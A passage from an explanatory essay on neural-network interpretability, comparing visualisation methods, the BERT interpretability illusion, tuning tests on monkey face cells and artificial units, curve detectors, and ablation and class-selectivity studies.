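| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, same display | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one reference image | not tested | about 65% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 60% | about 67% | 66–67% |

Optimised images clearly helped in the laboratory, but real photographs helped more, and participants were faster and more confident with them. Experts did no better than lay people, and units picked by researchers for their clear visualisations gave only slightly better results than random ones. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the test images were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how units respond to natural inputs. This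 is a fair answer for that purpose, but we can't use the comparison to judge which kind of image better describes a unit's response to unusual inputs.

Optimised images did no better than the alternatives on the covered photographs, where they should have had an advantage. Any kind of reference image improved participants' accuracy by only about seven percentage points. Choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have given about 63% accuracy. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, which may have limited how much any reference image could help.

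The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that scale alone makes units easier to interpret, even though larger networks have more units among which to divide their features. It collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine vision networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about one million to 400 million images. With real photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and neither more parameters nor more training images improved this. Some of the newest networks did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The largest of the nine is small by current standards, so these results may not hold for larger networks.

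The same study compared optimised images with real photographs for the seven networks that had an accepted way of producing visualisations, and the photographs were more helpful for all seven. One of these networks was trained to resist adversarial patterns, which are small changes to an image that mislead a network but mean little to people. Its visualisations were more useful than the ordinary version's, but still much less useful than photographs.

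All of these scores come from test images at the extremes of each unit's activation range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used less extreme test images, starting with ones that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of images do. Even with these, people's accuracy fell sharply when the references were real photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimised images. The activations showed no separate cluster at the top, so they gave no obvious reason to expect the unit to respond to something different at the top of its range.

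If a unit measures nearness to a prototype, knowing the prototype should help to rank both very near and moderately near inputs. The sharp fall in accuracy doesn't support this, but it doesn't refute a prototype reading either, because a unit may measure nearness in a space where distances don't match people's judgments of similarity.

### Showing a distribution of inputs

If a few extreme images say little about the rest of the range, one remedy is to show how a unit's activation changes the whole distribution of images. Zhou and colleagues start from the distribution of natural images, p(x), and look for another distribution, q(x), with a chosen average activation. Among all distributions that reach this average, they take the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

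q(x) = p(x) × exp(βa(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β depends on the chosen average. Every image remains possible, but those with a higher activation become more common.

Suppose the kitchen contains four 6-centimetre espresso cups, two 9-centimetre mugs and two 11-centimetre mugs. Their activations under max(0, height − 8) are 0, 1 and 3 respectively. With β = 0.5, the share of espresso cups falls from 50% to 25%, the share of shorter mugs falls from 25% to 20%, and the share of taller mugs rises from 25% to 55%. A list of the top two objects would show only the taller mugs.

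Zhou and colleagues show that this approach is also more stable than a threshold. With a threshold, a small change can suddenly add or remove images, and many of the images that pass may barely exceed it. But extreme activations can still dominate the new distribution. If we add the 40-centimetre bucket, which has an activation of 32, to the eight objects in the kitchen, it makes up 73% of the distribution even with β = 0.1.

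If a unit computes a weighted sum w·x and the data are normally distributed with covariance Σ, multiplying their density by exp(βw·x) shifts the distribution by βΣw and leaves its shape unchanged. The shift is along what the second section calls the pattern, while optimisation with a penalty on length moves along the filter. The new distribution, like an average of real inputs, can therefore hide a strong weight that only cancels a distractor.

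To sample from q, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise over many steps, and push the image towards a higher activation at each step. They tested this on 100 entries from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images expressed a shared concept, without being told which method had produced the images. On a scale from 1 to 4, the people gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for a form of activation maximisation and 1.95 for a method that controls an image generator through text prompts. The two AI models also gave the new method higher ratings.

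These scores show that the images are clearer, but not that they help anyone predict activations. The blinded comparison also left out real photographs, which were the more useful references in the earlier experiments. A diffusion model tends to make clear, natural-looking images, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this may hide things that affect the unit but don't look natural.

### One unit, four collections of text

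Gradient ascent suits images better than text because a pixel's brightness can be changed slightly, whereas a small step from "cat" along the gradient doesn't lead to another word. Some researchers have optimised text, but a common approach is to rank real text by how strongly it activates the unit. The top-ranked examples often share an obvious theme, but that theme may not be the unit's meaning.

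Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the theme can depend on which collection of text is used. For each of 624,712 sentences, they took the 768 activations that the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, produces for a marker at the start of the text. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and novels.

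Unit 221 illustrates the problem. Among the Quora questions, its strongest activations came from questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they came from sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they came from descriptions of characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Searching only one collection would have led to a clear and apparently well-supported description of the unit, but each collection would have led to a different one.

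Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences were chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a unit, but in only 14% of random sets. However, they also found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in activation space. A clear theme in the top ten therefore doesn't show that a unit is special, or that training gave that direction a meaning. On average, the same unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

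The geometry of a weighted sum explains much of this. Suppose that, in a two-dimensional activation space, questions from Quora lie around the point (2, 10), sentences from novels lie around (2, −10), and a unit's activation is the first coordinate. The top sentences come from the right-hand edge of each cluster. Sentences from different clusters may have equal activations although they lie about 20 apart, because the activation doesn't depend on the second coordinate. Within each cluster, the top sentences often lie close together. Since BERT places similar sentences near one another, these sentences share a topic, even if the topic has little to do with the first coordinate.

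Several findings fit this explanation. A simple classifier could use the activations to tell the four collections apart with high accuracy. The top sentences also tended to be closer together when annotators saw a pattern in them. Unusual sentences contributed to the illusion too. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of all places in the top-ten lists, but the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these questions. They add that annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns, so some of the themes may be imaginary.

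They also looked beyond the top of the list by dividing the sentences of a collection into five groups for each unit, from the lowest activations to the highest, and counting how often common words appeared in each group. If a word's frequency rises or falls through all five groups, the unit's activation varies with that word over its whole range. By chance, 1.7% of unit-word pairs would show such a trend. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs showed one, but only 1.9% did in all four collections at once.

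That last figure is still far above chance, because random trends would almost never appear in all four collections. So some directions in BERT are consistently related to certain words. But most of the trends in any one collection did not extend to all the others, so even a description covering the whole range of activations needs testing on several kinds of text. The experiment used one type of summary vector from one older model. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest repeating it with other models and layers. An entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary might behave differently.

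### What a preferred input can say about the four conditions

A prototype unit, as defined in the second section, must reach its highest activation at some finite input. One optimised image can't establish this, because the regulariser alone may have stopped the search. Repeating the search with progressively weaker regularisers can help. For a dot-product unit with a penalty on squared length, each halving of the penalty's weight λ doubles the result's distance from the origin, without limit. The results for a radial unit converge to its centre p.

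Ranking and optimisation both find inputs with high activations, but neither tests whether the activation falls off in every direction from the peak. Nine very different images with similar activations might lie on one ridge or on nine separate peaks. To find out, one has to move away from the preferred input in chosen directions and measure the response, as neuroscientists have done with the images that most excite neurons in the visual system.

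Preferred inputs are most useful for judging whether a unit's peak lies near real data. An optimised image that activates the unit far more strongly than any photograph, as Geirhos and colleagues found in ResNet-50, is evidence that the peak lies away from real data. The top items in a ranking of dataset examples are real by definition, but the unit's activation may keep rising beyond them. Comparing the optimised image with the top-ranked examples is therefore more informative than looking at either alone.

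The search for a unit's preferred input doesn't depend on whether later layers use the activation as a measure of nearness. The preferred input stays the same even if we set all of the unit's outgoing weights to zero.

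## How can one test whether a unit is tuned to a point or along a direction?

A search for a unit's preferred input ends at one input with a high activation and leaves open how the activation changes around it. To find out, we can start from that input, x*, change it gradually in a chosen direction v, and record

r(α) = a(x* + αv),

the activation after a step of size α, for both positive and negative steps. We then repeat this for many directions at right angles to one another. A curve that is highest in the middle and falls on both sides is a bell, and one that keeps rising from one end to the other is a ramp. A unit tuned to a point, as a prototype reading requires, gives a bell in every direction. A unit tuned along an axis gives a ramp in one direction and flat curves in all directions perpendicular to it.

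The radial unit in the second section is tuned to a point, and the dot-product unit is tuned along an axis.

In a space with many coordinates, testing a few random directions may miss the one along which a unit's response rises. With 50 coordinates, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 0.14 in size, so a random step changes a weighted sum by only about 14% as much as an equally long step along its weights. It is better to estimate the direction of the rise first and then test directions perpendicular to it.

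Neuroscientists have run the most thorough versions of this test, on neurons in the visual system of monkeys. They measure a neuron's firing rate in place of a unit's activation. The neuron's formula is unknown, so they have to infer the shape of its tuning from these measurements.

### A ramp along one axis and flat curves across it

Face patches are regions of a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, where many cells respond more to faces than to other objects. In one patch, called AM, researchers had earlier found cells that responded to only a few individuals, whatever the angle of the head. These cells looked like stored examples of those individuals. *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone, 2009) had reported that cells in another patch had mostly ramp-shaped responses to the geometry of facial features. But a cell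 with a ramp-shaped response along one direction could still have bell-shaped responses along others.

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, tested the other directions. They marked 58 landmarks by hand on photographs of 200 faces. The landmarks' positions describe a face's shape. They then warped each photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions, so that the faces differed only in appearance, such as eye and hair colour. For shape and appearance separately, they found the 25 directions along which the faces varied most. Each face became a point with 50 coordinates, and a program could draw a realistic face for any point in this space.

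They showed 2,000 randomly generated faces to two monkeys and recorded 205 cells. To estimate a cell's axis, they averaged the faces, giving more weight to those that made the cell fire more. This average is a pattern in the sense of the second section, and it points the same way as the filter if the coordinates vary independently and by equal amounts. The cells' responses rose along the axis, from lowest at one extreme to highest at the other.

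The responses of AM cells were nearly flat in directions perpendicular to the axis. Chang and Tsao compared them with simulated cells that responded less to faces further from one particular face, and that matched the real cells in noise and selectivity. The simulated cells had clearly bell-shaped response curves. The real cells' curves were also flatter than those of simulated cells whose preferred face was twice as far from the average as real faces are, or whose measure of distance weighted some directions up to eight times as heavily as others.

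They also calculated a cell's axis during the recording and immediately generated 144 new faces for that cell, on a grid with one side along the axis and the other perpendicular to it. Across 22 cells, responses varied only 8.5% as much in the perpendicular direction as along the axis, so faces at the same position along the axis made a cell fire at nearly the same rate even when they looked very different.

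This also explains the cells that seemed to store individuals. Suppose a cell fires only when a face's coordinate along the cell's axis is more than two standard deviations above average. The cell will respond to about 2% of faces, and those faces can differ in all 49 perpendicular directions. Someone who saw only the three faces that produced the strongest responses might conclude that the cell recognises three unrelated people.

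Chang and Tsao also fitted two formulas to the responses of 32 cells and used them to predict responses to other faces. A face's position along an axis explained 57% of the variance on average, and its distance from a stored face explained 42%. Noise in the recordings limits any formula to about 71%. The axis formula needed suitable coordinates to do well, and it explained only about 30% when the coordinates were taken directly from the pixels without aligning the landmarks.

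Rossion and Taubert (2017) objected in a commentary that the idea of one neuron firing for a single face is a straw man, because researchers had long proposed that many neurons identify a face together. This is a fair criticism of how Chang and Tsao presented the result, but it doesn't affect the comparison of formulas, since the stored-face formula allowed graded responses to many similar faces.

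A prototype could still lie far outside the range of the tested faces. If it is 2 units away, a step of 1 towards it shortens the distance by 1, and a step of 1 sideways lengthens it by √5 − 2 ≈ 0.24. If it is 10 units away, the sideways step lengthens the distance by only 0.05. A very distant prototype is therefore practically indistinguishable from an axis. But it would no longer resemble a face, so it would fail the requirement that the peak lie near real data.

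### Cells with more than one axis

The axis that Chang and Tsao measured describes a cell's responses to faces. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, asked whether the same axis also describes that cell's responses to other objects. They showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects and described each image with 60 coordinates from a late layer of AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. They fitted one axis to each cell's responses to objects and another to its responses to faces.

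The two axes were practically unrelated. The object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, whereas the face axes of the same cells pointed in many different directions. Neither axis predicted the responses that the other explained.

A bell-shaped response could produce this pattern. Suppose objects lie around (−5, 0), faces lie around (5, 0), and a cell's response peaks at (4, 0), on the side of the faces nearer the objects. The response then rises to the right among objects but to the left among most faces. However, Shi and colleagues found that the axes also changed with time. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's face axis pointed roughly the same way as its object axis. It then turned away, and in 62% of the cells in one patch it clearly reversed in the two main dimensions, although the picture had not changed. Neither a fixed bell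 nor a fixed axis can produce this change over time. Shi and colleagues interpret it as a switch from detecting that something is a face to telling faces apart.

Familiarity also changes the axis. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, She, Benna and colleagues (2024) estimated cells' axes from 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces, then looked at the responses to faces the animals knew. In AM and a neighbouring region, the strongest responses to familiar faces often came from the middle of the ramp. A second axis explained the responses to familiar faces as well as the first explained those to unfamiliar ones, so these mid-ramp peaks need not reflect bell-shaped tuning around a remembered face. In AM, the two axes began to differ about 105 milliseconds after the face appeared.

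Something closer to point tuning may arise at a later stage. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of 14 patients. In the ventral temporal cortex, which processes what objects look like, many signals varied along axes. In the medial temporal lobe, a later stage, single neurons responded to objects within a limited region of a space built from those axes. The signals from the cortex average over many neurons, so they don't show that each neuron there has an axis. A preferred region also needn't have a single peak. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a later stage can combine several axes to pick out one region. Salinas (2006), in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, argued on theoretical grounds that whether peaked or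 steadily rising response curves work better depends on the responses that later stages have to construct from them.

### Could a ramp be one side of a bell?

An experiment that samples only one side of a bell-shaped tuning curve will find a ramp, a response that rises steadily. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, found smooth bell-shaped curves when they optimised an image for a neuron and then varied it. They proposed that visual neurons signal distances to prototypes on a surface of possible images. Their later study, *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), examined how the shape of the curves depends on where they start.

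Its method uses trial and error instead of the gradient, which nobody can calculate for a living neuron. An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. A monkey sees each picture for a tenth of a second while an electrode records one site, usually the combined activity of several neurons. A search algorithm uses the firing rates to choose the next latent vectors, and over 10 to 60 rounds the site usually responds more strongly to the pictures. The main generator was BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of objects from 256 numbers.

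After each search, Wang and Ponce started from the average latent vector of the final round and moved along 10 to 20 perpendicular directions. Some changed the kind of object, while others changed things like its size or pose. They chose nine positions along each direction and adjusted the steps so that the pictures changed by similar amounts in all directions, according to a measure of how different two images look. Altogether they ran 55 experiments and analysed 1,088 directions. (The two groups below add up to 1,096, slightly more than the reported total.)

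| | After a successful search | After an unsuccessful search |
|---|---|---|
| Directions tested | 660 | 436 |
| Directions with a clear change in firing | 342 | 103 |
| Bells | 178 (52%) | 26 (25%) |
| Ramps | 41 (12%) | 37 (36%) |
| Neither | 123 (36%) | 40 (39%) |

The percentages refer to the directions with a clear change in firing. Wang and Ponce conclude that the same kind of neuron can show a bell-shaped or a ramp-shaped curve, depending on how close the starting image is to its peak. This is plausible, but they compared searches that succeeded with searches that failed, and failure may have other causes, such as a weak or noisy signal. A more convincing test would measure the same neuron's curves twice, once starting from its best image and once from a mediocre one.

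Bell-shaped tuning curves are largely what we should expect after a successful search. The search ends near a highest point of the unit's response, and if the response is smooth, it must stay flat or fall off on both sides along any path through that point, unless the point lies at the edge of the allowed range. The experiment also shows that many of these sites had a peak among BigGAN's pictures instead of responding more and more strongly as the pictures became more extreme.

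Only 27% of all the directions tested gave a bell-shaped tuning curve, and after successful searches, 318 of the 660 directions produced no clear change in firing. Some of the other curves may have been bells too shallow to detect with five to seven presentations of each picture. But the results would also fit a ridge, along which the picture can change without changing the response.

In the same study, Wang and Ponce found further evidence for flat directions by running a second search for each site with DeePSim, a generator that produces textures more readily than whole objects. In posterior inferotemporal cortex, the two searches reached similar firing rates with pictures that looked very different overall. For one site, one search produced a brown curved surface and the other produced a bird on grass whose neck had a similar curve. Wang and Ponce take this to mean that neurons respond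 to small local features that many pictures can share. If so, any prototype is a prototype of the curve, and the directions that change the rest of the picture should be nearly flat. The evidence for shared features is statistically clear but weak, with an average similarity of 0.414 between the two pictures when they came from the same site and 0.397 when they came from different sites.

### Can bells explain the face cells?

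If the ramps in Chang and Tsao's experiment were sides of bells, the responses should usually fall off across the axis as well. Suppose that the faces in an experiment lie within 1 unit of the average face, (0, 0), and consider two bells:

| Face | Narrow bell, exp(−‖x − p‖²/4.5), p = (2, 0) | Broad bell, exp(−‖x − p‖²/50), p = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| (0, 0) | 0.41 | 0.61 |
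| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) or (0, −1) | 0.33 | 0.59 |

The narrow bell and the broad bell both produce a ramp along the first coordinate. Perpendicular to that coordinate, the narrow bell falls by 20%, from 0.41 to 0.33, while the broad bell is almost flat. A bell much broader than the range of faces can therefore explain both of Chang and Tsao's main observations. Since BigGAN's pictures cover far more than faces, a unit with a broad bell in that space could easily seem tuned along an axis if it were tested only on faces.

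Broad bell-shaped tuning explains the selective cells in AM less well. These cells respond to only a few faces, so their responses must change steeply within the range of faces, while a broad bell changes slowly. A bell that was narrow in one direction and very broad in all others would fit, but for faces it would make the same predictions as tuning along an axis. One would have to test more extreme faces to find out whether the response eventually falls again. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* notes that it is unclear how the brain represents faces very far from the average.

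A neuron with bell-shaped tuning in one space can be tuned exactly along an axis in another. Suppose a generator has one latent number θ and produces pictures whose features are (cos θ, sin θ). A neuron that responds only to the first feature is tuned along an axis in feature space, but its response as a function of θ is cos θ, which peaks at θ = 0. The peak appears because the generator maps a straight line in latent space to a curved path in feature space. So Chang and Tsao's axes don't contradict Wang and Ponce's bells, which were also recorded from different cells.

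### What the least exciting images add

A curve measured in small steps from the peak doesn't show which inputs produce the lowest responses. In the kitchen unit, max(0, height − 8), the ReLU removes this information by giving 0 for both an espresso cup and a coin. Suppose instead that a neuron fires 5 times a second when nothing is in view and otherwise at a rate of 5 + (height − 8). A 10-centimetre mug gives 7 and a 6-centimetre espresso cup gives 3. A rate below 5 then shows that the object is shorter than 8 centimetres.

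In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) found many neurons of this sort in monkey visual areas V1 and V4. They trained neural networks to predict recorded responses to thousands of photographs and kept the 443 V1 and 205 V4 neurons whose responses the networks predicted well enough. They used the networks to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million more photographs. Some neurons responded strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. Others fired steadily even without an image, and photographs could raise or lower their rate.

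For the second group, Karantzas and colleagues searched for the most and least exciting images by ranking photographs and optimising images on the predicted response. A neuron's least exciting images had their own distinct feature. Between the two extremes, the response changed roughly in proportion to an image's similarity to one or the other. Describing these neurons only by their preferred feature would leave out half of their tuning.

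This fits an axis better than a narrow bell. A narrow bell is practically zero everywhere away from its peak, so its weakest inputs need not have anything in common. But it doesn't show that the responses are flat in every other direction. The results also depend on how well the networks predict responses to images the animals never saw. Karantzas and colleagues gave all images the same overall contrast within the part of the picture that affects the neuron, but they caution that differences in effective contrast may remain, especially for images that suppress firing.

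### Running the test on artificial units

For an artificial unit with a smooth formula, we can calculate how the curves bend without trying every direction. For small steps,

a(x* + αv) ≈ a(x*) + α g·v + ½α² v·Hv,

where g is the gradient at x* and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. (Wang and Ponce also used a Hessian, but theirs describes how quickly the picture changes, and they used it only to choose directions.) If g is not zero, x* isn't a peak, and the response along g starts as a ramp. If g is zero, the eigenvalues of H give the bend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. When all of them are clearly negative, the response falls off in every direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that the response is flat for small steps in that direction.

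At its centre, the radial unit exp(−||x − p||²) has the eigenvalue −2 in every direction. The ridge exp(−x₁²) has one eigenvalue of −2 and zeros for all other coordinates. For any smooth unit of the form f(w·x + b),

H = f″(w·x + b) wwᵀ,

which has at most one eigenvalue that isn't zero, however many inputs the unit has. This is the exact form of the result that Chang and Tsao approximated with thousands of faces.

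Constraining the inputs can make a unit tuned along a direction look as if it is tuned to a point. As the second section showed, even a plain weighted sum peaks at a single point if all inputs must have the same length R. At a distance α from that point along the sphere, the response is ||w||R cos(α/R), which is a bell-shaped curve. A useful control is to run the same test, with the same constraint, on a plain weighted sum, because only a difference between the two results is evidence about the unit.

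Networks made only of weighted sums and ReLUs need another method because they are piecewise linear. They divide the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every activation is an exactly linear function of the input. All second derivatives are therefore zero inside a region, and they don't exist on the borders where a ReLU switches on or off. The Hessian gives no information about tuning here. For example, three ReLU units can produce a tent,

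ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

which is 1 at x = 0 and falls in a straight line to 0 at x = −1 and x = 1. It has a clear peak, but its second derivative is zero on both sides. We have to take steps that are large enough to cross borders, as the neuroscientists do, and compare the values directly.

Piecewise-linear networks can thus have peaks, but a peak that falls off in every direction requires many units. Each ReLU that switches exactly at x* can bend the response in at most one new direction. If fewer ReLUs switch there than the input has coordinates, there is at least one straight line through x* along which no ReLU switches near x*. The activation is linear along that stretch, so it can't fall off on both sides of x*. For an image of 784 pixels, at least 784 ReLUs must therefore switch at the peak, counting each position in a convolutional network separately. If the search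 ended at a limit on the pixels' brightness, the limit can take the place of some of these ReLUs, but then the peak is partly a product of the limit.

The answer also depends on the space in which the input is varied. In the space of its own layer's inputs, a unit that computes f(w·x + b) is tuned along w by definition, so no test is needed. In the space of images, the earlier layers can turn the same axis into a peak, a ridge or several separate peaks. An image generator restricts the test to pictures that look natural, but it may leave out the unit's peak. Wang and Ponce saw this with neurons in V1, where none of 10 searches with BigGAN succeeded by their stricter criterion, whereas all 10 with DeePSim did. For a prototype reading, it is best to state the space before testing the unit in it.

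Chang and Tsao applied their test to a network they had trained to recognise 500 people from different angles. For the units in its final layer, an axis in face space explained 80.0% of the variance, and the distance from a stored face explained 67.5%. This surprised them because they expected each unit to respond most to one person and progressively less to others. A distance formula can therefore fit a unit quite well even when an axis fits it better, so a good fit on its own is weak evidence for a prototype.

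Artificial units and neurons differed in other ways. Shi and colleagues found that units from the AlexNet layer that supplied their coordinates had similar axes for faces and objects, unlike the face cells. This was inevitable because each unit has a single axis in that space by construction. An ordinary network that processes an image in one pass also gives each unit only one activation per image, so a unit's axis can't reverse after 100 milliseconds.

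Wang and Ponce used both DeePSim and BigGAN to search for the images that network units prefer. DeePSim led to higher activations in every layer they tested, even for the final units that classify objects. Neurons in posterior inferotemporal cortex responded about equally to images from both generators. A generator that finds a neuron's peak may therefore miss the peak of a unit in a network used to model vision.

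Artificial units avoid some of the difficulties of testing neurons. A neuron's response varies when the same picture is repeated, so noise can hide a shallow bell in a curve that looks flat. Most artificial units give the same activation every time, and a program can test thousands of directions instead of 20. But neurons have a maximum firing rate and ReLU units have no upper limit, so a bell in a neuron is no reason to expect one in a ReLU unit that prefers similar pictures.

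## Does the network use the unit as the prototype reading says?

Preferred inputs and tuning curves describe what activates a unit. The last condition for a prototype reading is that later layers use the activation as a measure of nearness. Testing this requires evidence from the rest of the network. The best-studied case is a group of ten units that respond to curves.

### Ten units that respond to curves

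*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes units in mixed3b, an early layer of Inception V1. Each unit responds to curved lines and boundaries in its own preferred orientation. The paper claims that curves themselves, not something that accompanies them, activate the units; that the units respond to many sorts of curve; that they have no meaningful second function; and that together they cover all orientations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven kinds of evidence for these claims, each of which rules out a different mistake.

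The optimised images always showed curves, even when the search rewarded variety. Since the search adds only what raises the activation, the unit can't merely be responding to things that occur alongside curves in photographs. Finding only curves despite the reward for variety also makes it unlikely that the unit responds about equally to several unrelated things. But these images have the weaknesses described earlier, and they don't show what activates the unit more weakly.

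To study those, Cammarata and colleagues used photographs and focused on one unit, 3b:379. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so someone looking only at the top examples might have called it a clock detector. Nick Cammarata took random images from every band of activation and sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing their activations. The highest activations came from clear curves in the preferred orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Weighted sums near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative ones from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. This suggests that the unit responds to curves at weaker activations too, rather than to something else.

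Photographs of curves also contain colours, textures and objects, so Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves at measured orientations. Simple drawings could raise the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the data set, and colour made little difference. Angles activated the unit less than curves did, and the activation grew as the corner became rounder, so the unit doesn't respond to just any shape with the right orientation. However, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations, whereas a smooth measure of nearness to a prototype would change only slightly.

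To measure tuning curves, they rotated photographs that strongly activated one unit. Its activation fell in a roughly bell-shaped curve on both sides of the preferred orientation, while that of a neighbouring unit rose. This rules out the possibility that the unit responds equally to curves of all orientations. Its response is bell-shaped along orientation, broad along radius, and nearly flat along colour and brightness. At most, then, it is tuned to a point in a space that describes images only by orientation and curvature.

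The other three arguments concern connections. The layer before mixed3b contains simpler curve units. At every point along its preferred curve, each curve unit in mixed3b has positive weights for simpler units whose orientation matches the curve there, and negative weights for those with the opposite orientation. The same weights apply to every image, so examining them can rule out a strong second cause of activation that no test image happened to contain. Olah and colleagues found no sign of such a cause, but they left unexplained many smaller weights, whose contributions can add up.

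They followed the outgoing weights and found that the next layer combines the curve units into units for circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional shapes. This rules out the possibility that the curve units respond to curves but have no effect on later layers.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues also built a replacement by setting the weights of a small network by hand. Its units responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations much as the originals did. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the replacement has about 50,000 parameters, and the person who set them did not look at the original network. Shah adds that, unlike the original, it is not robust to colours and textures. Passing this test requires an explanation specific enough to build from. The result shows that the method *Curve Circuits* describes can produce such responses,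 but the original may also use other methods, since different circuits can produce the same behaviour.

The evidence is very strong on what activates these units but weaker on how the network uses them, because only one of the seven arguments, the one from outgoing weights, concerns their use. None of the seven involves removing the units and measuring how well the network still classifies images.

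### Do selective units matter more?

Removing a unit, usually by fixing its activation at zero, is called ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to ask whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured class selectivity as

(m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂),

where m₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its average for all other classes. A unit with averages of 6 and 2 scores 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and one that treats all classes alike scores 0.

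Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the loss less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units increased the loss no more than removing others. They concluded that methods based on finding a unit's optimal input may be misleading.

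That warning is reasonable, but Morcos and colleagues note that their experiment measured selectivity for classes, not features. A curve unit is selective for a feature that clocks, cups and snakes share. If its average activation were 3 for clocks and 2 for the other classes, its class selectivity would be only 0.2, however precisely it responded to curves.

Overall performance can also hide a large effect on a few classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a direct reply, describes a unit selective for beds. Removing it hardly changed overall accuracy, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. With 300 equally common classes, drops of 23 and 15 percentage points in two of them would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.13 points. Gains in other classes can also offset these losses. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural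 Networks* (2019) reports that removing parts of VGG-19, another image classifier, lowered accuracy for some classes and raised it for others.

Identical units also have to be removed together to see what they do. Suppose two such units each add 3 to the total for the correct class, bringing it to 6, and the best rival class has a total of 2. If only one unit is removed, the correct class still wins by 3 to 2, so each unit seems unimportant when tested alone, but if both are removed, the correct class loses by 0 to 2.

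Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided ablation altogether. They added a term to the training loss:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity.

Training reduces class selectivity when α is negative and increases it when α is positive. They trained each version 20 times and left out the output layer, because its units have to be selective for classes.

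| Network and data | Class selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | reduced from 0.35 to 0.22 | up from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | reduced from 0.35 to 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 2.5 times | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 20 times | down about 2% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | reduced 10 times | down about 1% |

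Increasing selectivity, by contrast, lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting they tried. At the highest, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

The extra term could have moved class selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of reducing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination of activations with the highest class selectivity. That maximum also fell as the term became stronger, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed.

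These results show that image classifiers don't need many class-selective units to work well. But an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, and removing them could hurt its performance.

Later work suggests that a network's dependence on class-selective units changes during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity in early and intermediate layers rises sharply in the first few rounds of training and then subsides. Removing selective units from these layers does much more damage then than later in training. The selective units in a finished network may therefore be partly left over from a stage when the network depended on them more.

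### Testing a description over the whole range

Before testing what a unit does for the network, one needs a description that fits more than the unit's strongest responses. The description may have false positives, which are inputs that fit it but don't activate the unit. Finding them requires choosing inputs by the description. It may also have false negatives, which are inputs that activate the unit but don't fit the description. Finding those requires choosing inputs from the unit's whole range of activations.

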